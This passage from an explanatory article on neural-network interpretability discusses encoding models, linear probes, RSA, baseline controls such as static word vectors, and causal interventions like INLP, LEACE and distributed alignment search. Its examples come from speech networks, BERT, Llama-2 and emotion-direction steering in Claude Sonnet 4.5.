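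RSA has an equivalent check. The picture-matching network that Chrupała and colleagues studied might place two captions close together because their pictures are alike, and such captions also tend to contain similar speech sounds. They therefore predicted the similarities between transcripts from the similarities between pictures, then added the similarities between activations as a second predictor and measured the proportional fall in squared error. If the error falls from 100 to 80, the score is 0.2. At the top layers, adding the activations still reduced the error substantially.

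A third approach removes the baseline's information from the activations before decoding. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* removed everything a linear model could predict from triphones (sequences of three speech sounds). Guessing the most common word for each triphone is right 50.3% of the time, so a decoder could identify many words from activations that encode only short stretches of sound. After the removal, accuracy for longer words fell considerably even in the best layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, but it stayed well above the accuracy of this kind of guessing. Those layers therefore seem to encode words partly independently of their sounds.

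### Places, dates and static word vectors

In text networks, a strong simple baseline can reproduce much of a striking result. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) reported that linear decoders could predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models. They took this as evidence that such models learn more than superficial statistics of text. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which record the words that each word tends to appear near. A word has the same vector in every sentence, and a name with several words gets the average of their vectors.

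The static vectors predicted the coordinates of 39,585 places from the original study with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, and the year of death of 37,539 historical figures from the same study with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Gurnee and Tegmark's decoders had reached 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. Word associations alone therefore account for more than half of the scores, probably because texts about neighbouring places share vocabulary about language, institutions and climate. The decoders still scored much higher, and Barenholtz tries to find out what makes up the difference.

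Reducing the 4,096 activations of the smallest Llama-2 to 300, the size of the static vectors, lowers R² by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the number of columns doesn't explain why the activations predict better than static vectors. Averaging the network's own input vectors over the pieces of a long name gives about the same scores as static vectors, so the ability to combine those pieces doesn't explain the difference either.

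Much of the difference comes from knowing which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz showed this with vectors trained on Wikipedia, where each article has its own vector, so two people with the same name have different vectors. These entity vectors are also static. The table compares representations on the items that have an entity vector, and includes Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model.

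| Representation | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Within-country correlation | Median error | Year of death: R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
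| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia on places and come close to Llama-2 on dates. Barenholtz acknowledges that they have two advantages. The researcher picks the vector for the intended entity, while a language model has to infer the entity from its name. The vectors also come from the same encyclopaedia as the datasets. On places, they match Pythia only in R², which depends heavily on the largest errors. Pythia's typical error there is less than half that of the entity vectors.

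The within-country correlation tests whether a decoder recovers more than the country a place is in. Barenholtz subtracts the country's average from the true and predicted values and correlates what is left. If two towns lie at 50 and 46 degrees north and a decoder places them at 40 and 36, their correlation is perfect even though both predictions are off by 10 degrees. All the representations did poorly on this test, and none had a correlation above 0.14 for dates within centuries. Yet a predictor given only the country would reach an R² of 0.96 or more for places, and one given only the century would reach 1.00 for dates. A high R² can therefore come almost entirely from identifying the right country or century.

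Holding out whole groups is a harder test than a random split. When Barenholtz trained decoders on four continents and tested them on the fifth, every representation did worse than predicting the average coordinates. With periods of history held out, the static vectors again had negative scores, but Pythia reached 0.11 and Llama-2 0.19. Failures on this test are hard to interpret, because a decoder trained without the Americas can fit the other continents using directions that don't predict locations across the Atlantic. But they do show that success on a random split is not evidence of a single map covering the whole world.

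Barenholtz also removed from the activations whatever a linear model could predict from the static vectors. This removed a third or less of the activations' variance, but Llama-2's R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for coordinates, and from 0.78 to between 0.29 and 0.33 for year of death. To test whether any removal of that size would lower the scores, Barenholtz removed the same share of variance along random directions. To test whether the regression alone could lower them, he repeated the procedure with static vectors assigned to the wrong items. Neither control changed the scores much.

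The removal shows that the two representations overlap, but it doesn't show that Llama-2 encodes nothing else. Both encode the country, for example, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Barenholtz therefore removed country membership first and trained a new decoder on the rest. Its R² was close to zero, but its within-country correlations were 0.55 and 0.53, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original decoder. The original weights mainly separated countries, where most of the variance lies, so the first test understated how much the activations encode about location within a country. Removing the remaining static structure as well lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Most of the finer ordering therefore isn't linearly predictable from averaged word vectors, although entity vectors might account for more of it.

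This supports the main reply to such baselines, which is that their success doesn't show that the network lacks the property. A speech network that identifies Anna has information about her even if she can also be identified from a spectrogram. Word vectors that predict latitude arguably represent it too, in the sense that they contain the information in a usable form. But the baseline does undermine the inference from decoding to something more elaborate, such as an internal map. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack such a map, and says that their remaining advantage could come from richer word associations or from a different kind of structure. Explaining that advantage takes further tests, for instance with items whose location differs from what their names suggest.

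The other two cases in the paper show that the baseline needs to be strong. In one, language models separated sentences describing pain from sentences describing closely matched situations without it, scoring 0.91 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88. Counting keywords scored only 0.73, which made wording alone look like an insufficient explanation. In the other case, word vectors identified the emotion in stories whose writer had been forbidden to name it, because the remaining words still indicated it. This baseline can't address the separate evidence from experiments that steer a model along such directions.

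### Baselines for a study of speaker identity

A study of wav2vec 2.0 should report scores for a spectrogram averaged over the same recordings and for each layer of several untrained copies with different random weights. Vectors from a speaker-recognition network indicate how well the decoder can do on these recordings, but they don't set an upper limit. Chiu and colleagues found that the middle layers of general speech networks gave better scores for several attributes of the voice. For each baseline, the study should give the separate and combined scores so that readers can calculate both the plain and the conditional difference. In an encoding analysis, the researcher can fit the same speaker columns to the untrained network's activations and compare the explained variance with that of the trained network.

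The closest equivalent of Barenholtz's static vectors is a decoder that receives only the transcript. Franzreb and colleagues have shown that the words help identify LibriSpeech readers. If the transcript alone identified the readers nearly as well as layer 12 does, the layer's 94.5% would be weak evidence that it represents their voices.

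## Why a good fit does not show that the property is used

Suppose the speaker columns explain much of the variance in one layer of a speech network, and the result holds up against raw acoustics, untrained networks and random labels. This doesn't show that the network uses the speaker's identity, because the fit describes only how the activations depend on the speaker and not how they affect later computation.

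A property can fit the activations of a layer well even if the network does not use it, and a layer with two units is enough to show this. Suppose *s* is +1 when Anna is speaking and −1 when Ben is, and *t* is +1 for one sentence and −1 for another. All four combinations of speaker and sentence are equally common. The next stage multiplies each unit's activation by a weight and adds the results.

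| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Outgoing weights | Output | Variance explained by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10*s* | *t* | 0 and 1 | *t* | 99% |
| B | 0.1*s* | *t* | 10 and 0 | *s* | 1% |

In network A, the speaker's identity accounts for nearly all of the layer's variance but has no effect on the output. In network B, the output depends only on the speaker's identity, even though it accounts for just 1% of the variance. A linear decoder would identify the speaker perfectly in both. Encoding models, decoders and RSA don't test whether the output depends on the speaker's identity. To test that, a researcher has to examine the outgoing weights or change an activation and measure the effect on the output.

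### How far linear decoding goes

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise the same inference in neuroscience. They call it the decoder's dictum, the claim that being able to decode information from a pattern of brain activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. They use "represent" to mean that the activity carries the information and plays a role in the system because it does, so their definition includes use.

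They first reconstruct the best case for the dictum. If the brain stores information in patterns of activity, other parts of the brain must be able to read those patterns. In many theories, neurons do this by adding up weighted inputs, as a linear classifier does. If the classifier can recover a property, a neuron presumably can too, so the property is in a format the brain can use. Researchers generally reject this argument when the classifier is flexible and nonlinear, because such a classifier can extract information that the brain couldn't.

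Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers also exploit almost anything that distinguishes the conditions. For example, researchers can decode the orientation of a striped pattern from fMRI signals in the primary visual cortex. Neurons there encode orientation, but they are arranged in columns too fine for ordinary voxels to resolve. The classifier may depend on uneven sampling of the columns, on a large-scale bias in the brain's map of the visual field, or on responses to the pattern's edges. So the classifier may be using a different signal even where the brain represents the property.

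Even high decoding accuracy doesn't show that a brain area uses a property. In one fMRI study, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from activity in the primary visual cortex but only 65% from the middle temporal area, which specialises in motion. Low accuracy can also mislead. Another study failed to decode face identity from fMRI signals in a part of the macaque brain where single-neuron recordings show that it is strongly represented.

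Much of this objection concerns the scanner and doesn't apply to artificial networks. A researcher who studies wav2vec 2.0 has the exact numbers that the next layer receives and first multiplies by weight matrices. If a linear decoder can recover the speaker from a single frame, one row of suitable weights in the next layer could do the same. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make this point about neurons, provided the neuron receives input from enough of the pattern. Ritchie and colleagues deny that decoding shows that information in the brain is even usable, but linear decoding does show this for information in a network.

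A good fit doesn't show that the next layer's weights use the property. Training fixes those weights, and they may cancel the difference between speakers, as the zero weight does in network A. Transformer layers also add their results to their input instead of replacing it, so information can pass through several layers that do nothing with it. A researcher might then decode the speaker from every layer even if the network's output never depends on who is talking.

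Information that doesn't determine a network's final answer may still help the network reach it. Baker and colleagues describe the hypothesis that, in image networks trained only to categorise objects, a linear decoder can recover an object's pose from the intermediate layers but not from the input or output layers. Pose doesn't determine the category, but separating it from shape may help the network recognise an object from any angle. Decoding can't show whether the network relies on this separation.

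Comparing the decoder with behaviour gives somewhat better evidence that the property is used. Ritchie and colleagues describe a 2007 fMRI experiment in which people judged shapes. A decoder could identify the shape's category from activity in early visual areas and in the lateral occipital cortex, a region that responds to objects. In the lateral occipital cortex alone, decoding depended on whether the person had answered correctly, which suggests that its activity was more relevant to the decision.

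A similar test for a speech network would compare decoding accuracy between recordings it transcribes correctly and those it gets wrong. Ritchie and colleagues don't think a link between decoding accuracy and performance is enough, because the decoded activity may only correlate with other activity that drives the behaviour. They put more trust in models that predict behaviour from the arrangement of the activations. In two brain studies, people responded faster to stimuli whose activity patterns lay farther from a classifier's decision boundary. This test is more demanding, but it still doesn't involve changing the activity to see what happens.

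### What an encoding model shows about causes

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) works out which causal claims each kind of model supports. If a unit's activation depends statistically on the speaker, then the speaker affects the activation, the activation affects the speaker, or something else affects both. Choosing the speaker at random rules out the last two. If an encoding model can then predict a unit's activation from the speaker, the speaker affects that activation, directly or through other units.

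This causal conclusion concerns only the speaker's effect on the activations. To show that the network uses the information, the researcher also needs evidence of how the activations affect the output. A dataset of speakers and activations contains no such evidence, however many recordings it has.

A good fit doesn't even show that the speaker affects the activations unless the speaker varied independently of everything else. The recording does affect them, since the network computes them from it, but it is uncertain which property of the recording matters. In LibriSpeech, the speaker columns could fit well even if a layer responded only to the microphone. With a crossed design, in which every speaker is recorded with every microphone, it would be safer to conclude that something about the person affects the activations.

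Decoders are harder to interpret than encoding models, even in a randomised experiment. Suppose the speaker is coded as a number, unit 1 equals that number plus the loudness, and unit 2 equals the loudness alone. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 recovers the speaker, so the decoder gives unit 2 a large weight although the speaker has no effect on it. A decoder can also give no weight to a unit that the speaker does affect, if other units supply the same information. Weichwald and colleagues therefore conclude that a unit's relevance to a decoder does not by itself show whether the property affects that unit.

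Adding the network's output to the analysis doesn't show whether the network uses the property either. Suppose a transcription network makes more mistakes with Ben than with Anna. One unit tracks the speaker's pitch and another tracks vowel pronunciation, and only the vowel unit causes the mistakes. Because Anna and Ben also differ in pitch, the number of mistakes will predict the activations of both units. A researcher who fitted an encoding model with mistakes as the feature might wrongly conclude that the pitch unit causes them.

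The negative result is more informative. Under Weichwald and colleagues' assumptions, a unit whose activation is independent of the mistakes doesn't cause them. They also show, by combining models, that the pitch unit isn't a direct cause if it correlates with the mistakes but adds nothing to a decoder that already has all the other units. These rules assume that every statistical independence reflects the causal structure. That assumption can fail in a network if two effects cancel exactly.

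In an artificial network, unlike a brain, a researcher can record every activation that later layers receive, and the output is a fixed function of those activations. If a unit helps predict the output even when all the others are known, it must affect the output. Observation alone could in principle show this, but a layer of wav2vec 2.0 has 768 correlated units in every frame, and it is much easier to change an activation than to find recordings that differ in only one.

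Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against a related mistake, which they call the single-model-significance fallacy. If a model explains a significant share of the variance, this shows that the activations depend on the property, but not that the model describes the system's computation. Similarly, a significant linear correlation shows that two quantities are related, but not that the relation is linear.

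### The same output from different activations

The invented networks had weights chosen to make a point. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove how much freedom there is in general for a simple kind of network, which has two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. The first layer turns an input x into hidden activations W₁x, and the second turns these into the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible table of numbers Q,

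W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁.

So a researcher can replace the first layer's weights with QW₁ and the second layer's with W₂Q⁻¹. This changes the hidden activations, but the second layer undoes the change, so every output stays the same.

Take inputs (*s*, *t*), where *s* again gives the speaker and *t* the sentence, and a network that outputs both values unchanged. At first, each layer simply copies the two numbers. Now let

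Q = [*q* 0; 0 1] and Q⁻¹ = [1/*q* 0; 0 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The hidden activations become (*qs*, *t*), and the second layer divides the first of them by *q*. The table compares three values of *q*, using the squared distances between the four possible inputs for RSA.

| *q* | Variance explained by speaker | RSA correlation with speaker | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | −0.49 | *s*, *t* |
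| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | *s*, *t* |
| 10 | 99% | 1.00 | *s*, *t* |

The output depends on the speaker in exactly the same way in all three networks, but the scores cover almost the whole possible range. Other choices of Q also mix the two hidden units, so the four points form a parallelogram instead of a rectangle.

Some of the freedom comes from a source other than Q: the hidden layer can also respond to parts of the input that don't matter for the task, as long as the second layer cancels or ignores them. Braun and colleagues describe all the weights that achieve the lowest possible training error and pick out three classes of them, each with its own extra requirement. In the table, the size of a set of numbers is the sum of their squares.

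| Class of solution | Extra requirement | Distances between hidden activations |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | none | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | smallest combined map W₂W₁ | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | smallest total of hidden activations and second-layer weights | fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | smallest total of both layers' weights | fixed by the training data |

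Braun and colleagues showed how arbitrary the distances between hidden activations can be, using a task in which a network links items to their places in a hierarchy. They found a general linear solution whose hidden activations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar activations. The minimum weight-norm solution reflects both the hierarchy and the similarities between the inputs. Solutions within each minimum-norm class can still differ by a rotation or reflection of all the activations together, which leaves the distances unchanged.

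Braun and colleagues then ask why a network's activations would reflect its task. One possible reason is robustness to noise, but whether this explains it depends on where the noise enters. Noise in the input passes through both layers, so its effect on the output depends only on the combined map W₂W₁. Changing *q* does not change that map, so input noise affects all three networks in the example equally. Robustness to input noise favours least-squares solutions, whose hidden distances are almost arbitrary.

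Noise in the weights has a different effect. An error in a second-layer weight is multiplied by a hidden activation, so it does more damage when the activations are large. An error in a first-layer weight is multiplied by a second-layer weight, so it does more damage when those weights are large. With equal noise in both layers of the example, the average extra error is proportional to

(*q*² + 1) + (1/*q*² + 1),

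apart from a term that is the same for every *q*. The sum is 4 when *q* is 1 and about 102 when *q* is 0.1 or 10. Making the speaker very prominent in the hidden layer, or very faint, therefore makes the network fragile.

The best value of *q* also depends on the task. If the network had to output 4*s* instead of *s*, the second layer would multiply the speaker's unit by 4/*q*, and the sum would be smallest when *q* is 2. The speaker would then account for 80% of the hidden variance instead of 50%, because it has a larger effect on the output. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that robustness to noise in the weights selects minimum representation-norm solutions. This robustness also discourages activity that the output doesn't use, since a small error in a weight of zero would let that activity reach the output.

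A defender of the original inference can therefore reasonably reply that if training favours small weights and activations, the hidden layer will tend to drop what the task doesn't need, so a good fit is some evidence of use. Braun and colleagues agree that ordinary training may have such a tendency, but they think researchers need to justify the assumption in each case. Good performance on new data isn't enough to justify it, because a network can perform well with almost any hidden activations.

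The proofs cover only two-layer linear networks. For networks that set negative activations to zero, Braun and colleagues rely on known changes that don't affect the network's output. One is to multiply a unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, much as in the example. Another is to add units whose outgoing weights are zero, whatever their incoming weights. Such a unit could track the speaker perfectly and account for most of the layer's variance without affecting the output.

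They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted digits for the whole training set stayed the same. This shows that a network can have such activations without changing its predictions, but it doesn't show that training normally produces them. Before the alteration, the network had learned activations that grouped the images by digit.

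### What ordinary training produces

Experiments show that the share of variance can be misleading even in networks trained without such tampering. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The two properties were statistically independent, and each had its own output. The networks reported both perfectly on new lists.

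Lampinen and colleagues then fitted an encoding model to the layer just before the output and measured the explained variance on held-out data. Their follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. Both properties played the same role from that layer onwards, since each output was a weighted sum of the layer's activations. Someone who ranked the properties by explained variance would have concluded that the network relied mostly on the easy one.

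RSA was similarly misleading. A network trained on both properties looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard property didn't look particularly similar to each other, even though they had learned the same task.

The easy property had a larger share of the variance partly because of the order of learning. The networks learned it almost immediately, but its share kept growing long afterwards, especially while they were learning the hard property. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed, but the easy property still had the larger share.

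Another reason for the gap between easy and hard properties is that a network can compute a complex property in several ways. To check whether exactly one of two entries is 1, it can test for "at least one, but not both" or for "only the first, or only the second". These methods leave different intermediate results in the activations, and a single column for the final answer captures only some of them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore replaced that column with one for each of the 16 possible patterns of the four relevant entries. This didn't close the gap by itself, but it did when the network also learned the hard property first, and in some cases the hard property then scored slightly higher than the easy one.

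These results affect how to interpret the ranking of properties in wav2vec 2.0. Loudness is simple to compute from a recording, while a word's grammatical role takes many more steps. If speech networks behave like these small ones, acoustic features could explain more variance than syntactic ones even if the network relied on both equally. Likewise, the small contribution of the speaker columns is weak evidence that the transcription network makes little use of the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers and image networks, but report that the architecture, training method and task can weaken or even reverse them.

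The same experiments help explain why activations can contain information that a network doesn't use. In the small networks, the two outputs depend on only two directions in the last hidden layer, so variation in every other direction has no effect on the answers. Some information is also present before training, as in the untrained speech networks. A linear decoder could recover the easy property from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

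*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) describes a related case in language. Networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another encoded linguistic properties that the task didn't require. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks received, rather than from training on the task.

A large share of explained variance is still informative. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the easy property did affect their networks' behaviour, and that two networks can look similar because some of their computations are the same. But it is risky to assume that the well-fitting properties are the only ones a network uses. In the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, a computer can compute on encrypted data without decrypting them, so it uses information that no simple decoder could find. This is too slow for many practical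 purposes, which may be one reason networks tend to use more readable formats.

Changing the activations can show whether a property is used, but it doesn't remove this bias, because researchers usually test properties they have already found with regression, clustering or a similar analysis. If an intervention on the speaker changes the output, the network uses the speaker, but the output may also depend on a property that accounts for 5% of the variance and that nobody thought to test. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend first describing the network's behaviour as fully as possible, then checking which parts the known properties fail to explain.

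## Changing the activations to test whether the property is used

A researcher could find out which of the two-unit networks, A or B, uses the speaker's identity by setting the speaker's unit to zero in each. Network A's output would stay the same, and network B would output zero for every recording. This kind of change is called an intervention.

In a real layer, such as one in the version of wav2vec 2.0 tuned for transcription, information about the speaker is spread over many units. Before changing any activations, the researcher states which output should change, such as the number of wrong words or the difference in errors between Anna and Ben. The researcher then uses training recordings to find the directions along which the layer's activations differ between speakers. For new recordings, the researcher changes the activations along those directions and lets the remaining layers run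 as usual. Erasing removes the differences between speakers, steering adds a fixed amount along a direction, and swapping copies in the value from another recording.

After an erasure, a new decoder trained from scratch on the changed activations should no longer be able to identify the speaker. Testing the old decoder isn't enough, because it may fail only because it relied on the erased direction, while another direction still encodes the speaker. The erasure must also affect the output more than an equally large random change to the activations does, since almost any disturbance makes a network perform worse.

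### Erasing one direction

Let w be a vector of length 1 that points along the speaker direction, and h the activations for one frame. The product w·h measures how far h extends along w, so subtracting that much of w removes it:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

Suppose a layer has two units, one for the speaker and one for the phone, and h = (1, 2). The true speaker direction is (1, 0), and erasing it leaves (0, 2), with the phone untouched. Now suppose the researcher wrongly estimates the direction as (0.8, 0.6), perhaps because the speakers said different phones in the training recordings. Then w·h = 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2, and

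h′ = (1, 2) − 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.6, 0.8).

The phone's value has dropped from 2 to 0.8, so if the transcript gets worse, the damaged phone information could be the reason. Information about the speaker also remains. For another speaker saying the same phone, with h = (−1, 2), the same erasure leaves (−1.32, 1.76). The phone's value is now 0.8 for the first speaker and 1.76 for the second, so it depends on who is talking.

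### Repeated projection and LEACE

Even a good decoder may not give the right direction to erase. Suppose *s* is +1 for Anna and −1 for Ben, and *a* is the loudness of the frame, which varies independently of the speaker. Unit 1's activation is *s* + *a*, and unit 2's is *a*. A decoder can recover the speaker perfectly by subtracting unit 2 from unit 1, but the two speakers' average activations differ only in unit 1.

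Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear decoder, erases the direction it relies on, and repeats this until a new decoder does no better than guessing the most common class. In the example, the first round leaves half of the speaker difference in each unit. The second round removes the remaining speaker difference but also removes the loudness.

| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
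| Original | *s* + *a* | *a* |
| INLP, first round | *a* + *s*/2 | *a* + *s*/2 |
| INLP, second round | 0 | 0 |
| LEACE | *a* | *a* |

Least-squares concept erasure, introduced in *LEACE* (2023), does it in one step. The paper proves that no linear decoder can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activations. LEACE makes the averages equal while moving the activations as little as possible, as measured by mean squared distance:

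h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − m)

Here m is the overall average. W rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction and no correlations, P keeps only the directions associated with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two speakers, this is equivalent to predicting the speaker from the activations with the best linear model, then subtracting the difference between the speakers' averages, scaled by the prediction. In the example, the prediction is unit 1 minus unit 2, or *s*, and LEACE subtracts it from unit 1 only.

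*LEACE* compares its method with INLP on BERT, using 18 part-of-speech tags. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360. After INLP, a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag.

### What erasure showed about BERT

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), an influential early test of this kind, used INLP on BERT, a model that learns by predicting hidden words. Elazar and colleagues erased one linguistic property at a time from the activations that BERT's word-prediction stage receives, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the first experiment the words were visible, so accuracy before erasure was high, at 94%. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

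| Property erased | Decoder accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
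| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A decoder could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but erasing this property didn't hurt BERT's predictions at all. Coarse part of speech was also easy to decode, and erasing it lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for the random control. Across the six properties, decoder accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure, although six is too few to say much about properties in general.

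The drop to 7.1% is weaker evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations than it appears. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves only 30, and random removal lowered accuracy nearly as much. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with hidden words, INLP went through 820 directions for this property, which is more than the layer's 768 dimensions. Accuracy was then 4.7% for both the erasure and its control.

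In the hidden-word experiment, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random removal. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase endings in the task it was trained for, although the test with visible words showed no sign of this.

To check whether INLP had removed more than the intended property, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network as extra inputs and retrained its last stage. Accuracy rose to 97% for coarse part of speech, about the same as with this retraining but no erasure. For grammatical relations it reached only 74%, so the erasure had removed other information too.

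The choice of method also affected where in BERT part of speech seemed to matter. When INLP erased it from one layer at a time, the damage was greatest at layer 6. With LEACE, there was little damage before layer 8, and the damage was greatest at layer 11. Layer 11 is the better estimate because INLP removes hundreds of dimensions.

*LEACE* also erases part of speech from every layer of larger language models. The erasure must be fitted one layer at a time because changing a layer alters the input to all later ones. In LLaMA-7B, it raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random dimensions left the error at 0.69. An older linear method that ignores correlations between units raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting tokens from their overall frequency (2.90). Using only that method would have greatly overestimated how much the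 model relies on part of speech.

These random controls erase the same number of directions but don't account for how far the activations move. Directions that separate nouns from verbs probably carry more of the variance than random ones, so erasing them moves the activations further. A stricter control would enlarge the random change until it moved the activations as far as erasing the noun-verb directions does.

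### Erasing the speaker from speech networks

Erasing speaker information does the least damage to phone information if the speaker directions are perpendicular to the phone directions. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (Liu, Tang and Goldwater, 2023) found that they are nearly perpendicular in two versions of CPC and a related network called APC, all trained to predict upcoming sound. Liu, Tang and Goldwater averaged the activations for each of 40 LibriSpeech speakers and each of 39 phones, then used principal component analysis to find the main directions of each set. In the larger CPC network, the average similarity between each of the top 20 speaker directions and the phone direction most similar to it was 0.13, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

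That number should be compared with a baseline, because random directions in a 512-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. The best match among 39 random directions would be about 0.11. But having many dimensions doesn't by itself produce the separation. Mohamed and colleagues found that in an untrained CPC network, the two main speaker directions were closely aligned with the main phone directions.

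Liu and colleagues then erased all 40 speaker directions with the projection formula. In the larger CPC network, a linear decoder's error rate for speakers rose from 0.45% to 82.3%, while its error rate for phones hardly changed (from 25.2% to 25.4%). Different speakers' versions of the same three-phone sequence also became easier to match, with errors falling from 4.1% to 3.8%. But the erasure was incomplete, since the decoder still did much better than guessing among 40 speakers, which would be wrong 97.5% of the time. When they estimated the directions from 251 other speakers, the decoder misidentified the speaker in only 65.5% of frames.

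Gubian and colleagues extended the analysis to their wav2vec 2.0 networks trained on different languages, using a measure that Mohamed and colleagues had introduced, cumulative residual variance. To calculate it, a researcher erases the main speaker directions one after another, records how much of the variance between phone averages remains after each erasure, and takes the area under the resulting curve. A score of 1 means that the speaker directions are perpendicular to the phone directions. They were largely perpendicular for every combination of training and test language.

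The separation was slightly weaker for lexical tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words in Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai. This is unsurprising because speakers also differ in pitch. It means that erasing speaker information from a Mandarin transcription network could also damage tone information, and the researcher might mistake the resulting errors for evidence that the network uses the speaker's identity. Tones and phones were most separate from each other in Mandarin and least in Thai. They were more separate in languages where they depend less on each other in speech, although three languages can't establish a general rule.

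These experiments show that much of the speaker information can be removed with little loss of phone information. They don't show whether the networks use the speaker information, because none of them fed the changed activations back into the network. CPC would be interesting to test because the speaker was almost perfectly decodable, even though recognising the speaker gave no direct advantage in training, where the wrong continuations came from the same speaker as the true one. Removing the speaker information from CPC's activations and passing them to its prediction stage would show whether its predictions depend on that information.

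### Swapping values between recordings

With erasure, the researcher usually predicts only that the output will get worse. A swap allows a prediction of what the output will become. To give Ben's frame the speaker value of Anna's, the researcher computes

h′ = h_Ben + (w·h_Anna − w·h_Ben)w.

If Ben's frame is (−1, 2), Anna's is (1, 5) and w is (1, 0), the result is (1, 2), which combines Anna's speaker value with Ben's phone value. A network tuned to identify speakers should now output "Anna". If the network also transcribes speech, its transcript should still contain Ben's words. General damage to the layer is unlikely to produce both outputs.

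A common version is distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions to swap. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. An invertible matrix converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the property. The researcher swaps those coordinates between two inputs and converts the result back into activations. Training adjusts the matrix, but not the network, until the swaps give the predicted outputs. The score is the share of new pairs for which they do.

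DAS searches for directions that produce the predicted output, so it can find ones that the network doesn't normally use for the property. Suppose unit 1 tracks the speaker (+1 for Anna, −1 for Ben), but the next stage uses only unit 2, which is zero for every real recording. Swapping along the direction (1, 1)/√2 turns Ben's (−1, 0) into (0, 1) and Anna's (1, 0) into (0, −1). The output now switches with the speaker as predicted, even though it never depends on the speaker in normal use. Grant and colleagues cite earlier work by Makelov and co-workers showing that DAS can produce interactions of this kind.

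### Steering emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, combined decoding with steering in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions. Each emotion had 12 stories on each of 100 topics. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. Some of these directions responded to things unrelated to emotion, so they also removed the main directions in which activations varied on emotionally neutral text.

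They then asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities, such as formatting data into tables or helping someone commit fraud. They used these choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" direction more strongly tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" direction more strongly tended to have lower scores (−0.74).

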